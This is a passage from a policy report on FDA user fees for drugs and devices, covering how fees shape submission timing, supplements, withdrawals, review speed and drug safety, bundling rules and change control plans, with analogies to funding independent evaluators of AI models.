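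Something similar probably happened in 2025, on a smaller scale. The FDA received 448 generic applications in the first ten months of the fiscal year, according to Lachman Consultants' *September 2025 Unofficial Approval Numbers and a Guess at FY 2025 Performance* (2025). The full-year total was 600, so 152 arrived in August and September, compared with about 90 in a typical two months. The fee was due to rise by more than 10%, and Lachman Consultants' *GDUFA Fee Schedule for FY 2026 Hits the Street* (2025) had noted in July that September is usually busier for this reason.

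Single months can mislead, however. FDA's *Generic Drugs Program Monthly and Quarterly Activities Report* records one new generic application in October 2025. A government shutdown had begun, and the agency couldn't accept new applications that owed a fee. The FDA received an unusually high 108 applications in October 2016, but Pink Sheet's *Another ANDA Submission Surge Begins* linked the increase to a new ten-month review goal as well as a lower fee.

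It is less clear whether companies rushed to apply before generic fees first began in October 2012. The FDA had 2,866 generic applications pending on the first day, according to *The generic drug user fee amendments* (Berndt, Conti and Murphy, 2018). But the backlog had been growing for years, and reviews were taking about 31 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generic Drugs and GDUFA Reauthorization*. Companies also had less to gain from rushing because Congress imposed a one-time fee on applications already in the backlog. Settling the question would require monthly application counts from 2012.

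For brand-name drugs, the FDA's fee notices give only yearly counts, which can't show whether applications rose in September. A company that applied on September 30, 2023 instead of the next day saved about $800,000. If many had done so, fiscal 2023 should have had more paying applications than fiscal 2024, but it had fewer. A brand-name company has less freedom to move its date, because it must wait for trial results, and delay is expensive. When the fee fell by $81,250 in October 2026, a company expecting $100 million a year in sales would have saved less than a third of one day's sales by waiting.

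### What happened when changes became free

The best evidence about charging for updates comes from a fee that Congress abolished. Until October 2017, generic companies paid half an application fee for each "prior approval supplement", a request to make a major change to an approved drug. They have never paid for "changes being effected" supplements, which cover moderate changes. Trends in these free supplements therefore give a rough idea of how the number of prior approval supplements would have changed if the fee had stayed.

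| Fiscal year | Major changes (fee until October 2017) | Moderate changes (always free) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 415 | 6,324 |
| 2018 | 1,103 | 6,488 |
| 2019 | 889 | 8,017 |
| 2020 | 1,133 | 9,660 |

In the first year without the fee, supplements for major changes rose by 166%, while those for moderate changes rose by less than 3%. Companies submitted 15 supplements for major changes in September 2017, the last month of the fee, and 83 that October.

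The 166% figure is probably too high. March and April 2018 accounted for a third of that year's supplements for major changes. Supplements connected with special safety programs, which the FDA's later counts leave out, may explain part of that spike. Without those two months, the average was still 72 a month, compared with 35 the year before. The fiscal 2019 count, which excludes the safety-program supplements, was more than double the 2017 figure. Other parts of the generic program changed on the same day, but the change in fees is the most obvious explanation for why one type of supplement doubled while the other barely changed.

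Some companies had evidently put off changes until they could submit them without a fee. But a delay of a few months can't explain why the numbers stayed high for years, so the fee must also have been holding down the number of supplements. Companies may have combined several changes in one supplement, decided that some changes weren't worth making, or described major changes as moderate ones. The last would be the most worrying for safety. If companies had been mislabeling changes on a large scale, supplements for moderate changes would have fallen after 2017. They didn't, but a few hundred mislabeled changes would be hard to spot among more than 6,000.

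This matters more for AI than the evidence on original applications, because most of what a developer ships after a first release is a change to an existing model. A fee that barely affects whether a company submits a valuable new product can still strongly affect whether it submits an update.

### Choosing a cheaper route

A company might seek orphan status to avoid the application fee, but this is hard to test because orphan status also brings much larger rewards. The company gets a tax credit for clinical trials and seven years of exclusivity, during which the FDA generally can't approve the same drug from a competitor for the same disease. If exclusivity protects even $50 million in profit, it is worth more than ten times the fee. A rise in orphan applications would therefore be weak evidence that companies were avoiding the fee.

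A more specific sign of fee avoidance would be companies using the orphan "loophole", which means getting a drug approved for a rare disease and then adding a common one. But the few companies known to have done this may have started with the rare disease for scientific or commercial reasons.

It is also hard to tell whether companies responded to the half fee for applications that need no clinical data. The lower fee saves a company about $2.3 million, but avoiding a new trial can save far more. A company that develops a product to avoid a new trial would probably do so even without the discount.

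Medical devices should offer a clearer test of whether fees change what companies submit. The law sets the fee for each type of device submission as a percentage of the fee for a full premarket application (FDA, 2025), so ordinary annual increases raise all the fees in proportion and hardly change which route is cheapest. But in fiscal 2018 a fee was introduced for the De Novo route, which is for novel devices of low or moderate risk that have no close equivalent on the market. Some companies might have responded by claiming that their device resembled an existing one, which would let them use a cheaper route. The 2017 agreement also set goals for faster De Novo reviews, however, so even here the fee wasn't the only thing that changed. Companies may plausibly have switched routes to avoid the fee, but this is undocumented, and ASPE's review cites no study of the effect.

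Device companies can ask the FDA for feedback before submitting, without paying a fee. According to ASPE, requests rose from 1,820 in fiscal 2013 to 3,170 in fiscal 2021, and in some years exceeded the program's plans by as many as 1,000. The lack of a fee may have encouraged this growth, but so could the increasing complexity of devices.

### Dropping products, and the burden on small firms

In October 2017, generic companies began paying an annual fee based on how many approved applications they hold. These were the rates for fiscal 2026:

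| Approved applications held | Annual fee |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | $191,838 |
| 6 to 19 | $767,351 |
| 20 or more | $1,918,377 |

A company with 20 approvals could save $1.15 million a year by giving up one of them, while a company with 100 would save nothing. According to Pink Sheet, the FDA estimated before the fee began that some companies would withdraw applications to reduce what they owed.

Withdrawals of approved generic drug applications at least doubled in fiscal 2018, to 442. The FDA had recorded only 214 withdrawals the year before, and that count included applications it hadn't yet approved. Withdrawals of approved applications then fell to 195 in fiscal 2019, 137 in fiscal 2020 and 82 in fiscal 2024. It looks like companies were clearing out products they no longer wanted once they had to pay to keep them.

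This before-and-after comparison has no control group, so it is weaker than the evidence on supplements. The timing within each year is also inconsistent. Of the 75 approved applications withdrawn in the last quarter of 2025, 72 were withdrawn in October, when the annual fee is due, but the FDA recorded no withdrawals in October 2023. A better test would check whether companies just above a threshold withdrew more than others. It also matters whether the products were still on sale, since withdrawing an approval that a company had stopped using years before would not affect patients.

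Brand-name companies have a similar incentive to discontinue a product before October 1. PDUFA VII's rule on products that return later in the year suggests that Congress expected some companies to exploit the date, but it is unclear whether many had tried.

Flat fees cost companies with few approvals more per approval. A generic company with one approval pays $191,838 for it each year, while one with 1,000 approvals pays about $1,900 for each. In the working-paper version of their study, Berndt and colleagues found that a very large share of companies held fewer than five approvals in 2017, while a few held hundreds or thousands. A small company can save on the fee only by dropping all its products.

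Berndt and colleagues argue that the original generic fees, which included a charge on each factory, made it harder for new companies to enter and gave large ones an advantage. For example, at the fiscal 2026 rate of $238,943 for a US factory making finished drugs, the fee adds about 24 cents to each tablet if the factory makes a million a year, and almost nothing if it makes a billion. According to ASPE's summary of *Economic Impacts of the Generic Drug User Fee Act Fee Structure*, Dong, Boehm and Zheng (2017) reached a similar conclusion about small and new firms.

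Both studies are mostly about who pays, and neither establishes how many companies left the market because of the fees. Berndt and colleagues found that the number of generic manufacturing facilities fell by 10% to 11% between 2013 and 2017, but production was also moving abroad, and there was no comparable group of factories that paid no fees. Congress changed the fees in 2017 partly to reduce large companies' advantage. By fiscal 2027 the factory fees were falling, which Lachman Consultants took as a sign that the number of facilities was growing again.

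Small device companies get more help. In fiscal 2023, a small business paid $110,387 for a full premarket application instead of $441,547. The annual registration fee had no exceptions that year, according to ASPE. The FDA can now waive it for companies with sales under $1 million if paying would cause hardship, according to Lachman Consultants' *FDA Announces FY2027 MDUFA Fees* (2026). The new waiver suggests that even a fee of several thousand dollars was a problem for some very small firms.

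### Better applications, or earlier ones?

Generic applications follow much the same refund rule as brand-name ones. At the fiscal 2026 rate, a company loses $89,562 if the FDA refuses its application as incomplete, which should encourage companies to check their work.

Applications have improved by this measure. The FDA refused 142 generic applications in fiscal 2017, or about 11% of the number it received. In fiscal 2024, when the fee was much higher, it refused 24, or about 3%. The higher fee may have helped, but companies also learned what the FDA expected, and a refusal delays sales whatever the fee. No study separates these causes.

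A deadline for a fee increase could have the opposite effect, by tempting companies to apply before they are ready. There is some sign that this happened in the September 2017 rush. In the next three months, the FDA refused 45 generic applications that it classed under the old fee program, so companies had presumably submitted them before October. If nearly all of these came from the 289 applications of August and September, the refusal rate was around 16%, compared with 11% for fiscal 2017 as a whole. This is a rough estimate, because the FDA doesn't publish the month in which companies submitted the applications it refused.

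Only 122 of the 694 generic drug approvals in fiscal 2024 came in the first round of review. Free resubmission probably isn't the main reason so many applications fail that round, though being able to answer the FDA's objections without paying again might encourage companies to submit weak applications and let the FDA find the problems. Companies already have a strong reason to get the application right the first time, because ASPE expects a higher rate of first-round approvals to save them much more than halving the generic application fee, which it calculates would cut development costs by just 1.2% on average.

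## Did the fees make drug review faster, and did they make it less independent?

Drug reviews became much faster after 1992, and PDUFA probably caused most of the change. Its effect on the FDA's independence is harder to establish, partly because critics often don't separate three features of the program: companies pay the agency that judges their products, the agency works to deadlines, and companies help negotiate those deadlines. The best evidence of harm concerns the deadlines, though FDA officials dispute it.

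### What the FDA promises, and who negotiates it

The FDA aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications, which are for drugs that may be a significant advance on existing treatments, within six. These periods start at the 60-day filing date, according to BIO, so a standard review takes about a year from submission. The FDA promises a decision, which can be a refusal, and no law requires it to meet the deadline, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* points out.

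According to the American Action Forum, the FDA holds a public meeting and takes comments before each round of talks on these goals. It then negotiates with industry and publishes minutes of each meeting within 30 days. Patient and consumer groups don't take part in the negotiations, but the FDA consults them at least once a month. They can criticize the agreement during another comment period and at a second public meeting before it goes to Congress.

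Congress can change the agreement. But according to BIO, when the fees were close to expiring in past cycles, the FDA prepared layoff notices for thousands of reviewers. A lapse would also hurt companies, because their applications would wait longer, but it would hurt the FDA more.

The FDA also depends more on fees than it once did. Fees supplied 42.5% of the budget of its main drug center in fiscal 2006, according to the National Academies. By fiscal 2022 they supplied 66% of the budget for the agency's whole human drugs program, according to ASPE, and BIO now puts their share of drug review funding at over 75%. The law protects a minimum level of public funding but doesn't stop the fees from growing faster.

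### How much faster reviews became

Estimates of review times differ because researchers count different drugs and years. KFF Health News gives an average of 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001. Grabowski and Wang's *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* cites a 2005 study by Berndt and colleagues in which review times fell from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 months in 2002. Berndt's team attributed about two-thirds of that drop, or six to seven months, to PDUFA and the rest to a decline that had begun before the law.

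Much of the gain presumably came from hiring. The number of review staff rose from 1,277 in 1992 to 2,365 in 2002, according to BIO. But the deadlines had a separate effect. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) showed this with data on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, it estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug it hadn't yet approved, after adjusting for staff levels.

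For priority drugs with a six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in month six as in month four. By month eight, the rate had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. The approval rate for standard drugs peaked in month twelve when their deadline was twelve months, and in month ten after the deadline was shortened to ten months. Approvals did not bunch at these points in the review before PDUFA.

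### What the speed was worth

*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) tried to weigh the value of earlier access to drugs against the harm from unsafe ones. An earlier version, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005), measured both in life-years. It put the benefit of faster access at the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. To estimate the harm, it looked at drugs that companies submitted under the first two versions of PDUFA and that later left the market for safety reasons. Attributing all of that harm to PDUFA gave an "extreme upper bound" of about 56,000 life-years lost.

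*Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) estimates the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at most at $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Subtracting the highest cost from the lowest gain still leaves a net gain of $1.4 billion.

The upper bound on harm may be too low, because the injury counts came from voluntary reports to the FDA, which capture only a fraction of cases. Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, shows how much the missing cases could matter. In The Lancet in 2005, David Graham and colleagues compared patients on Vioxx with patients on similar painkillers and estimated that Vioxx had caused at least 88,000 serious heart attacks in the United States. If 44% were fatal, as they assumed, and each person who died lost ten years of life, the total loss would be about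 387,000 life-years, more than the highest estimate of what PDUFA saved.

An FDA official dismissed the estimated deaths as the product of a model, and the agency might also have approved Vioxx under the old system. But a single drug can reverse the result of these calculations, so they can't show that PDUFA was worth it overall.

### Does a faster review mean a riskier drug?

*The risk we bear* (Olson, 2008) compared new drugs that had faster and slower reviews, using the serious adverse reactions reported in the first two years on the market for 310 drugs approved between 1990 and 2001. A review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more serious reactions and 11% more deaths from reactions, according to a government summary, AHRQ's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*. For the average drug, which had about 312 reports of serious reactions, that would mean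 37 more.

Olson adjusted for how widely patients used each drug, how novel it was, and whether other countries had approved it first. Grabowski and Wang made similar adjustments for drugs introduced between 1992 and 2002, and also relied on voluntary reports, but found no link between review time and serious reactions. They point out that PDUFA could have raised risk by giving reviewers less time for each drug, or lowered it by paying for more reviewers. If Olson's estimate is right, the six or seven months that Berndt's team credited PDUFA with saving would have meant roughly 8% more serious reactions per drug.

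Both studies found that drugs had more serious reactions when they reached the US market sooner after their launch abroad. In the 1980s, most new medicines went on sale in other countries first, so the FDA could learn from foreign patients before deciding. Once the United States became one of the first markets, rare side effects more often appeared first in American patients. A more careful review wouldn't have fixed this, since even a trial with several thousand people will usually miss a reaction that affects fewer than one in a thousand.

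Comparisons of drugs from before and after 1992 also conflict. Berndt and colleagues found that the share of new drugs withdrawn from the market hadn't changed. Wolfe (2014) cites a later study that found more withdrawals and more new boxed warnings, the most serious warnings on a US drug label.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter acknowledged some. After he corrected them and added newer data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved close to the deadline had received a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*. That is about 13 drugs in the first group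 and 11 in the second, so reclassifying even a few would noticeably change the result.

The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with other drugs, using a sample of 337. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The FDA and companies also issued more safety alerts about them.

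These drugs may have been harder cases. The FDA could approve a clearly good drug early, while a drug with worrying data took until the deadline and would be more likely to cause problems even if nobody had rushed. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. They also compared these drugs with ones approved at the same stage of review before PDUFA, when there was no deadline, and got similar results. But a drug approved in its eleventh or twelfth month in the 1980s had gone through unusually quickly, so it may have been an easier case than one approved at that point in the 1990s.

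A later paper casts doubt on whether more time would have helped. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) found that drugs with priority status or a boxed warning at approval had more serious problems later, but that other easily quantified information from the review generally didn't predict them. It concluded that reviewers might not have been able to avoid the problems with the data they had. Two of the researchers had earlier challenged Carpenter's findings.

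That is a reasonable objection to the idea that reviewers missed dangerous drugs, but it is weaker against another explanation. Carpenter and colleagues suspect, based on records of the FDA's advisory committees, that an approaching deadline cuts short the final discussions about warnings and managing a drug's risks. Poor discussion of a label would be hard to detect in easily quantified data.

Regulators also rush when there is no formal deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before major holidays. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, December accounted for 18.64% of approvals, more than twice the average for other months. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported adverse effects. Neither companies' submission dates nor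 the drugs' novelty explained the pattern. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators were trying to finish pending work before the month, year or holiday.

An FDA spokesperson replied that almost 40% of approvals came in December during the 1980s and up to 1992, and that approvals had been more spread out since, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*. This doesn't answer the safety finding, but it suggests that PDUFA replaced one large annual rush with many smaller ones. The study's American figures begin in 1980, so they include years of heavy December bunching before any company paid a fee.

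### Payment, deadlines and the negotiating table

The FDA gains little fee revenue directly from approving a drug. Companies owe the application fee whatever the agency decides. They owe the annual program fee, which supplies most of the money, only on approved products, but the FDA sets that fee to meet a revenue target. An extra approval brings in less than 0.03% of the target until the agency next sets its rates, and then it only lowers everyone's fee.

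Olson's study comes closest to separating the effect of payment from the effect of speed. When the analysis adjusted for review time, the user fee variables had little association with adverse reactions. The test is limited because fees and deadlines were introduced together, but the result fits the evidence from Cohen and colleagues that regulators rush even when no fee depends on their speed.

Payment and deadlines are partly linked, however. Carpenter and colleagues note that the FDA could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its goals, which makes the deadlines harder to ignore. Reviewers might rush less under the same deadlines if the agency had secure public funding.

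Industry's role in the negotiations has probably affected the FDA's priorities more than its decisions on particular drugs. According to BIO, companies supported the original fees on the condition that all the money went to improving the review process. For the first ten years, the FDA couldn't spend fees on monitoring drugs after approval. From fiscal 2003 it could, for up to three years per drug, and the 2007 renewal set aside $225 million for safety work on marketed drugs, about 11% of planned spending. The National Academies found that the drug center's growth under PDUFA had largely gone to shorter reviews and related processes, including meetings with industry.

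Industry doesn't always get its way. In the latest agreement, the FDA succeeded in keeping the discount for US trials. But the talks are about what companies will pay for, and companies have reason to prefer faster reviews to closer monitoring of products already on sale.

Critics often combine these points. Consumer Reports' *PDUFA IV* argued that reliance on industry money had undercut the FDA's independence and that the law had shifted resources toward speed without a matching increase in safety work. Spending the same fees differently can fix the second problem, as the 2007 renewal partly did. But if being paid by industry biases reviewers, only another source of money would help.

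People who know the FDA well still disagree about how the fees affected it. In POGO's *FDA Depends on Industry Funding*, Michael Carome of the advocacy group Public Citizen said the system had tilted the agency toward industry's interests. Former commissioner David Kessler, who helped set up the fees, thought they had strengthened the agency on balance, but warned of "subtle biases".

A related complaint is that the FDA now accepts weaker evidence. *Speed, Safety, and Industry Funding* (Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim) reviewed the first 25 years of the program and credited the fees with speeding up approvals when the agency was short of public money, according to a summary by Wonder (2017). But the fees are not the only possible cause of changes in approval standards. In 1988, after pressure from AIDS activists and others, the FDA created a faster development process for drugs for life-threatening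 diseases. In 1992 it began "accelerated approval", which lets a company rely on an indirect measure, such as how long a tumor takes to grow, before it has shown that patients live longer. These programs would have changed the evidence behind new drugs even without the fees.

### An AI evaluator that can advise but not block

A deadline has a different effect on an evaluator that can't block a release. If the FDA misses its goal, the drug stays off the market, but if an advisory AI evaluator runs out of time, the developer can release the model anyway, as it could under the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology analyzed. The evaluator would have no approval decision to rush, but it might skip slow tests or finish its report too late for the developer to fix anything.

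Two features of drug review would help AI evaluators. The FDA gets time to check that an application is complete before the review clock starts, and it can meet its goal by telling the company that the drug isn't ready. An AI evaluator's clock could likewise start only once the evaluator has working access to the version the developer plans to release. If time ran out, the evaluator could publish a list of the tests it hadn't finished.

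Charging companies for their own reviews is a bigger threat to independence when the reviewer can't block a product. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that the FDA's power to set rules for testing depends heavily on its role as gatekeeper. Drug companies have a strong incentive to behave well because they will need approval for their next product. A company that resents a refusal can't take its next drug to a different US regulator, so the FDA doesn't risk losing its fees by being strict.

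In a voluntary scheme, an AI developer could respond to a harsh report by submitting fewer models, and the evaluator would lose the fee for each one withheld. Charging the same fee whatever the result wouldn't remove that pressure. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so losing even one could take away a large share of the evaluator's budget. A legal duty to submit models would remove most of this threat, even if the evaluator couldn't block a release.

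Experience with drug user fees also suggests keeping the length of the evaluation window out of fee negotiations. If an evaluator can't delay a release, the window limits how much testing it can do, and developers would have a strong incentive to bargain for a short one. Congress could require developers to pay for the evaluations and still set the length of the window itself.

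## How does the FDA tell a new product from a change to an old one?

A drug company pays about $4.6 million to file a new application and nothing to file a supplement. Without a rule for counting applications, a company could put three drugs into one application and pay once, or describe a new drug as a change to an old one and pay nothing. The FDA has guidance on bundling, which means putting several products or changes into one submission, and a regulation that sorts changes to approved drugs by risk. Neither was designed for software, which changes much more often. For medical devices that use AI, the agency now authorizes some updates in advance.

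### What counts as one application

The FDA's bundling rules, in *Submitting Separate Marketing Applications and Clinical Data* (2004), depend mostly on what a product contains and how patients take it.

| What differs between two versions | Separate application? |
|---|---|
| Active ingredient, or combination of ingredients | Yes |
| Route of administration, such as by mouth or by injection | Yes, unless the composition is identical |
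| Dosage form, such as tablet or liquid | Yes, unless the composition is identical |
| Strength | No, if the ingredients, form, route and general use are the same |
| Inactive ingredients, such as colors and preservatives | No, unless the difference needs its own clinical studies |
| Container | No |
| Disease, dose, schedule or patient group | No, if the company asks for all of them at once |

The FDA interprets "active ingredient" strictly. Two salts of the same drug count as different active ingredients, so each needs its own application. The exceptions for route and dosage form are also narrow, such as the one for a vial of sterile liquid that patients can either inject or inhale.

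These rules don't match fees closely to the FDA's workload. A company can request approval for several diseases in one application and pay one fee, even if each disease has its own clinical trials. The FDA may then split the application between review offices and give each part its own reference number, but the fee stays the same. A new dosage form that needs only absorption studies probably takes much less work to review, yet the company pays another half fee for it.

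The fee for a new use can also depend on when the company requests it. The FDA doesn't want companies to add a use to an application it is already reviewing, a practice it calls "developing the product on the review clock". A company that wants to add a use before approval should file a separate original application, which can mean another full fee. If it waits until after approval, it can request the use in a free supplement.

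Suppose a company finishes a trial of its drug for a second disease while the FDA is still reviewing the drug for the first. The company can pay $4.6 million to file for the second use now, or wait until the first is approved and file for free. If it expects the second use to bring in $100 million a year, the fee would equal 17 days of sales, so it would probably pay.

If a company bundles products that should have been separate, the FDA asks for the missing fees. The company can appeal, and the mistake doesn't stop the review.

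The guidance dates from 2004, when a supplement that needed clinical data cost half the full application fee. Congress ended that charge in 2017, so filing such a change as a supplement instead of a new application now saves the whole fee rather than half. The FDA's *Assessing User Fees Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments of 2017* (2020) still directed companies to the 2004 guidance to tell an original application from a supplement, and the FDA still lists that guidance as final.

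### One drug, counted several ways

Suppose a company develops a tablet for arthritis, later develops an injection of the same drug, and then finds that both also work for psoriasis. These would be its application fees at fiscal 2027 rates:

| Step | What the company files | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Tablet for arthritis | New application | $4,600,753 |
| Injection for arthritis | New application | $4,600,753, or $2,300,376 without clinical data |
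| Psoriasis, added to both after approval | Supplements | $0 |

The injection needs its own application, even if the company files for both on the same day, because its route, dosage form and composition all differ from the tablet's. The fees total $9,201,506, or $6,901,129 if the FDA needs only absorption studies for the injection. Adding psoriasis as a use incurs no fee, although the company may have to run large new trials to get it approved.

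The annual program fee uses a smaller unit, since each strength counts as a product. Suppose the tablet comes in three strengths and the injection in one, but the company sells the injection in both a prefilled syringe and an auto-injector, a device that delivers a set dose when the patient presses it against the skin. The FDA generally charges separately for an auto-injector, even if a syringe holds the same strength, so the company owes five program fees, or $2,084,285 a year. For injectable biological products, the agency considers both the total amount of the drug and its concentration, so the same dose in twice as much liquid can count as another product.

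The FDA says it separates auto-injectors from syringes and vials only to calculate the program fee. Under the bundling rules, filled syringes and vials of the same product can share an application. The company in the example has one active ingredient, two applications and five products, and the FDA uses each count for a different purpose. A law on AI models could likewise charge once per model family and still require tests of every version.

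### Sorting changes to a drug by risk

Once a drug is on sale, the company may want to move production to another factory, use a different bottle or revise the label. Under 21 CFR 314.70, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application), the FDA sorts such changes by how likely they are to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency in a way that could affect its safety or effectiveness.

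The FDA classifies a change with "substantial potential" for harm as major, and the company needs the agency's approval before it sells the changed drug. Major changes include a new formula, a different sterilization method and most changes to the label.

For a change with "moderate potential" for harm, the company must file a supplement at least 30 days before it starts selling the changed drug. If the FDA responds within those 30 days that the change is major or that information is missing, the company has to wait. For some moderate changes, such as adding a quality test or strengthening a warning on the label, the company can go ahead as soon as the FDA receives the supplement. This lets companies act quickly when a change makes the drug safer, whereas weakening a warning generally needs approval first.

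A change with "minimal potential" for harm, such as stamping a code on a tablet or correcting the wording of a label, only has to appear in the company's next annual report. The company still has to assess the effects of the change and report its data.

The company first decides which class a change belongs to. If it treats a manufacturing change as moderate and the FDA later rejects the supplement, the agency can order the company to stop distributing the drug. The regulation's long lists of examples also limit disputes over what "substantial" means.

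The FDA's bundling rules base the fee on the kind of product, which is usually easy to establish. Its risk classes require more judgment, but for brand-name drugs they now affect only how long a company has to wait. Because the risk class doesn't change the fee, these companies have one less reason to understate a risk. Generic drug companies still had that reason until 2017, when the fee on their major changes ended.

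Drug companies can also agree with the FDA in advance on how to handle some manufacturing changes. A company submits a protocol listing the tests it will run after a certain type of change and the results it must get. If the FDA approves the protocol, the company may later be able to report that type of change in a lower risk class. The regulation has included this option since at least 2004, long before the FDA adapted the idea for AI.

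### When a software change needs a new submission

By mid-2025 the FDA had authorized more than 1,247 medical devices that use AI, up from fewer than 100 in 2018, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. They include programs that look for disease in medical scans. Many devices reach the market through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and the FDA then "clears" it.

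A manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and for any major change to its intended use. The rule is stricter for high-risk devices that went through full premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness needs a supplement unless an exception applies.

The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply the difficult word, "significantly", to software. Under the 2016 draft, as RAPS summarized it, an update usually needed no new submission if it only improved cybersecurity or only returned the device to its cleared specifications. A new submission was likely if the change could create or alter a hazardous situation, or if it affected how the device worked clinically. A flowchart took manufacturers through these questions, one of which, as quoted by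 MPO, a trade magazine for device makers, was whether a change needs a new safeguard against "a hazardous situation that could result in significant harm".

Manufacturers should compare a changed device with the version the FDA most recently cleared, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2016). Otherwise, a manufacturer could make twenty updates, each trivial compared with the one before, and end up with a very different device that the agency had never reviewed. When a manufacturer does file a new 510(k), it should also describe the smaller changes it has made since its last filing, according to Arnall Golden Gregory (2016), another law firm.

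Manufacturers apply the test themselves, and the FDA may not learn the result. The Digital Medicine Society notes that manufacturers must document every change, even those that need no submission. But for a device cleared through a 510(k), that documentation stays in the manufacturer's files. The FDA learns less about minor software changes than about minor drug changes, which must appear in an annual report.

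Where the FDA draws the line has been politically contentious. In 2011 the agency published a draft update of its general guidance on device changes, and the reaction was so hostile that Congress ordered it to withdraw the draft and start again, according to the National Law Review. When the FDA issued the replacement, it said it didn't intend to make significant policy changes. An AI regulator that tried to widen its definition of a new model could expect similar resistance, especially if each new model incurred a fee.

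### Authorizing updates in advance

This test works badly for AI devices because manufacturers usually retrain a model to change how well it performs. A manufacturer that retrained its model every few months might need a new submission each time. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that the traditional approval process relies on a product staying the same, which is unrealistic for systems that learn from new data.

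In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve or clear a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan along with the device and describes the updates it expects to make. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can make those updates without another submission. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August of that year. It recommends that a plan contain three parts:

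- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The December 2024 version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, has the same parts and illustrates them with invented cases. In one, hospital software sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the retrained version still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. The manufacturer retrains the model, runs the agreed tests and meets the target, so it can release the update.

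In a second version of the case, the manufacturer retrains the same model and unexpectedly finds that it can now predict that a patient will become unstable. To advertise this ability, the manufacturer needs a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

Other cases show how narrow a plan is meant to be. A program that analyzes photographs of skin could run on new smartphones if their cameras met the plan's specifications. It couldn't switch to heat-sensing cameras, and the manufacturer couldn't offer it directly to patients instead of doctors. In another case, a manufacturer of ventilator software made a change the FDA had agreed to in the plan, but it needed a new submission because it checked the results against a different reference standard from the one it had promised.

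The FDA recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The changes have to keep the device within its intended use, and changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan doesn't give a manufacturer blanket permission to replace its model. Within those limits, a plan can still be flexible. It can allow different updates at different hospitals, so that one authorization covers many slightly different versions. The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself.

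If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" under federal law. Shipping it across state lines is then illegal, and the FDA can seek to have it seized.

Manufacturers have begun to use these plans for real products. Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, was updated under a plan that the FDA had authorized with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original. The developers also kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the update did no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

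Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024, only 28 (16.7%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. More than half of those 28 were in radiology. The figure may understate current interest, since the FDA didn't issue final guidance until that December. It is also unclear how many of the other 140 devices had models that the manufacturer intended to retrain. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the later guidance covers all three main routes to market and includes a decision flowchart, which may make plans easier to write.

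Plans only help with changes that a manufacturer can foresee and describe in detail, which may exclude the most important improvements. The FDA also relies on the manufacturer to run the tests and judge the results. When the manufacturer later files a new submission, it should summarize the updates it has made, but the agency doesn't intend to reassess whether those updates were adequate. If a manufacturer misread its test results, the FDA might not find out until the device failed in use.

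Deciding how specific a plan should be can also be hard. The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider planned from the start, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give. A vague plan could allow almost any change, while a very precise one would soon be out of date.

Change control plans also affect fees, because an update that needs no submission has no submission fee. At fiscal 2027 rates, a manufacturer that would otherwise have filed ten supplements of one common type for a high-risk device would save $955,100. The bundling rules let a company cover related products with one paid application, and a change control plan similarly lets it cover a series of updates over time.

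### How much of this would work for a neural network?

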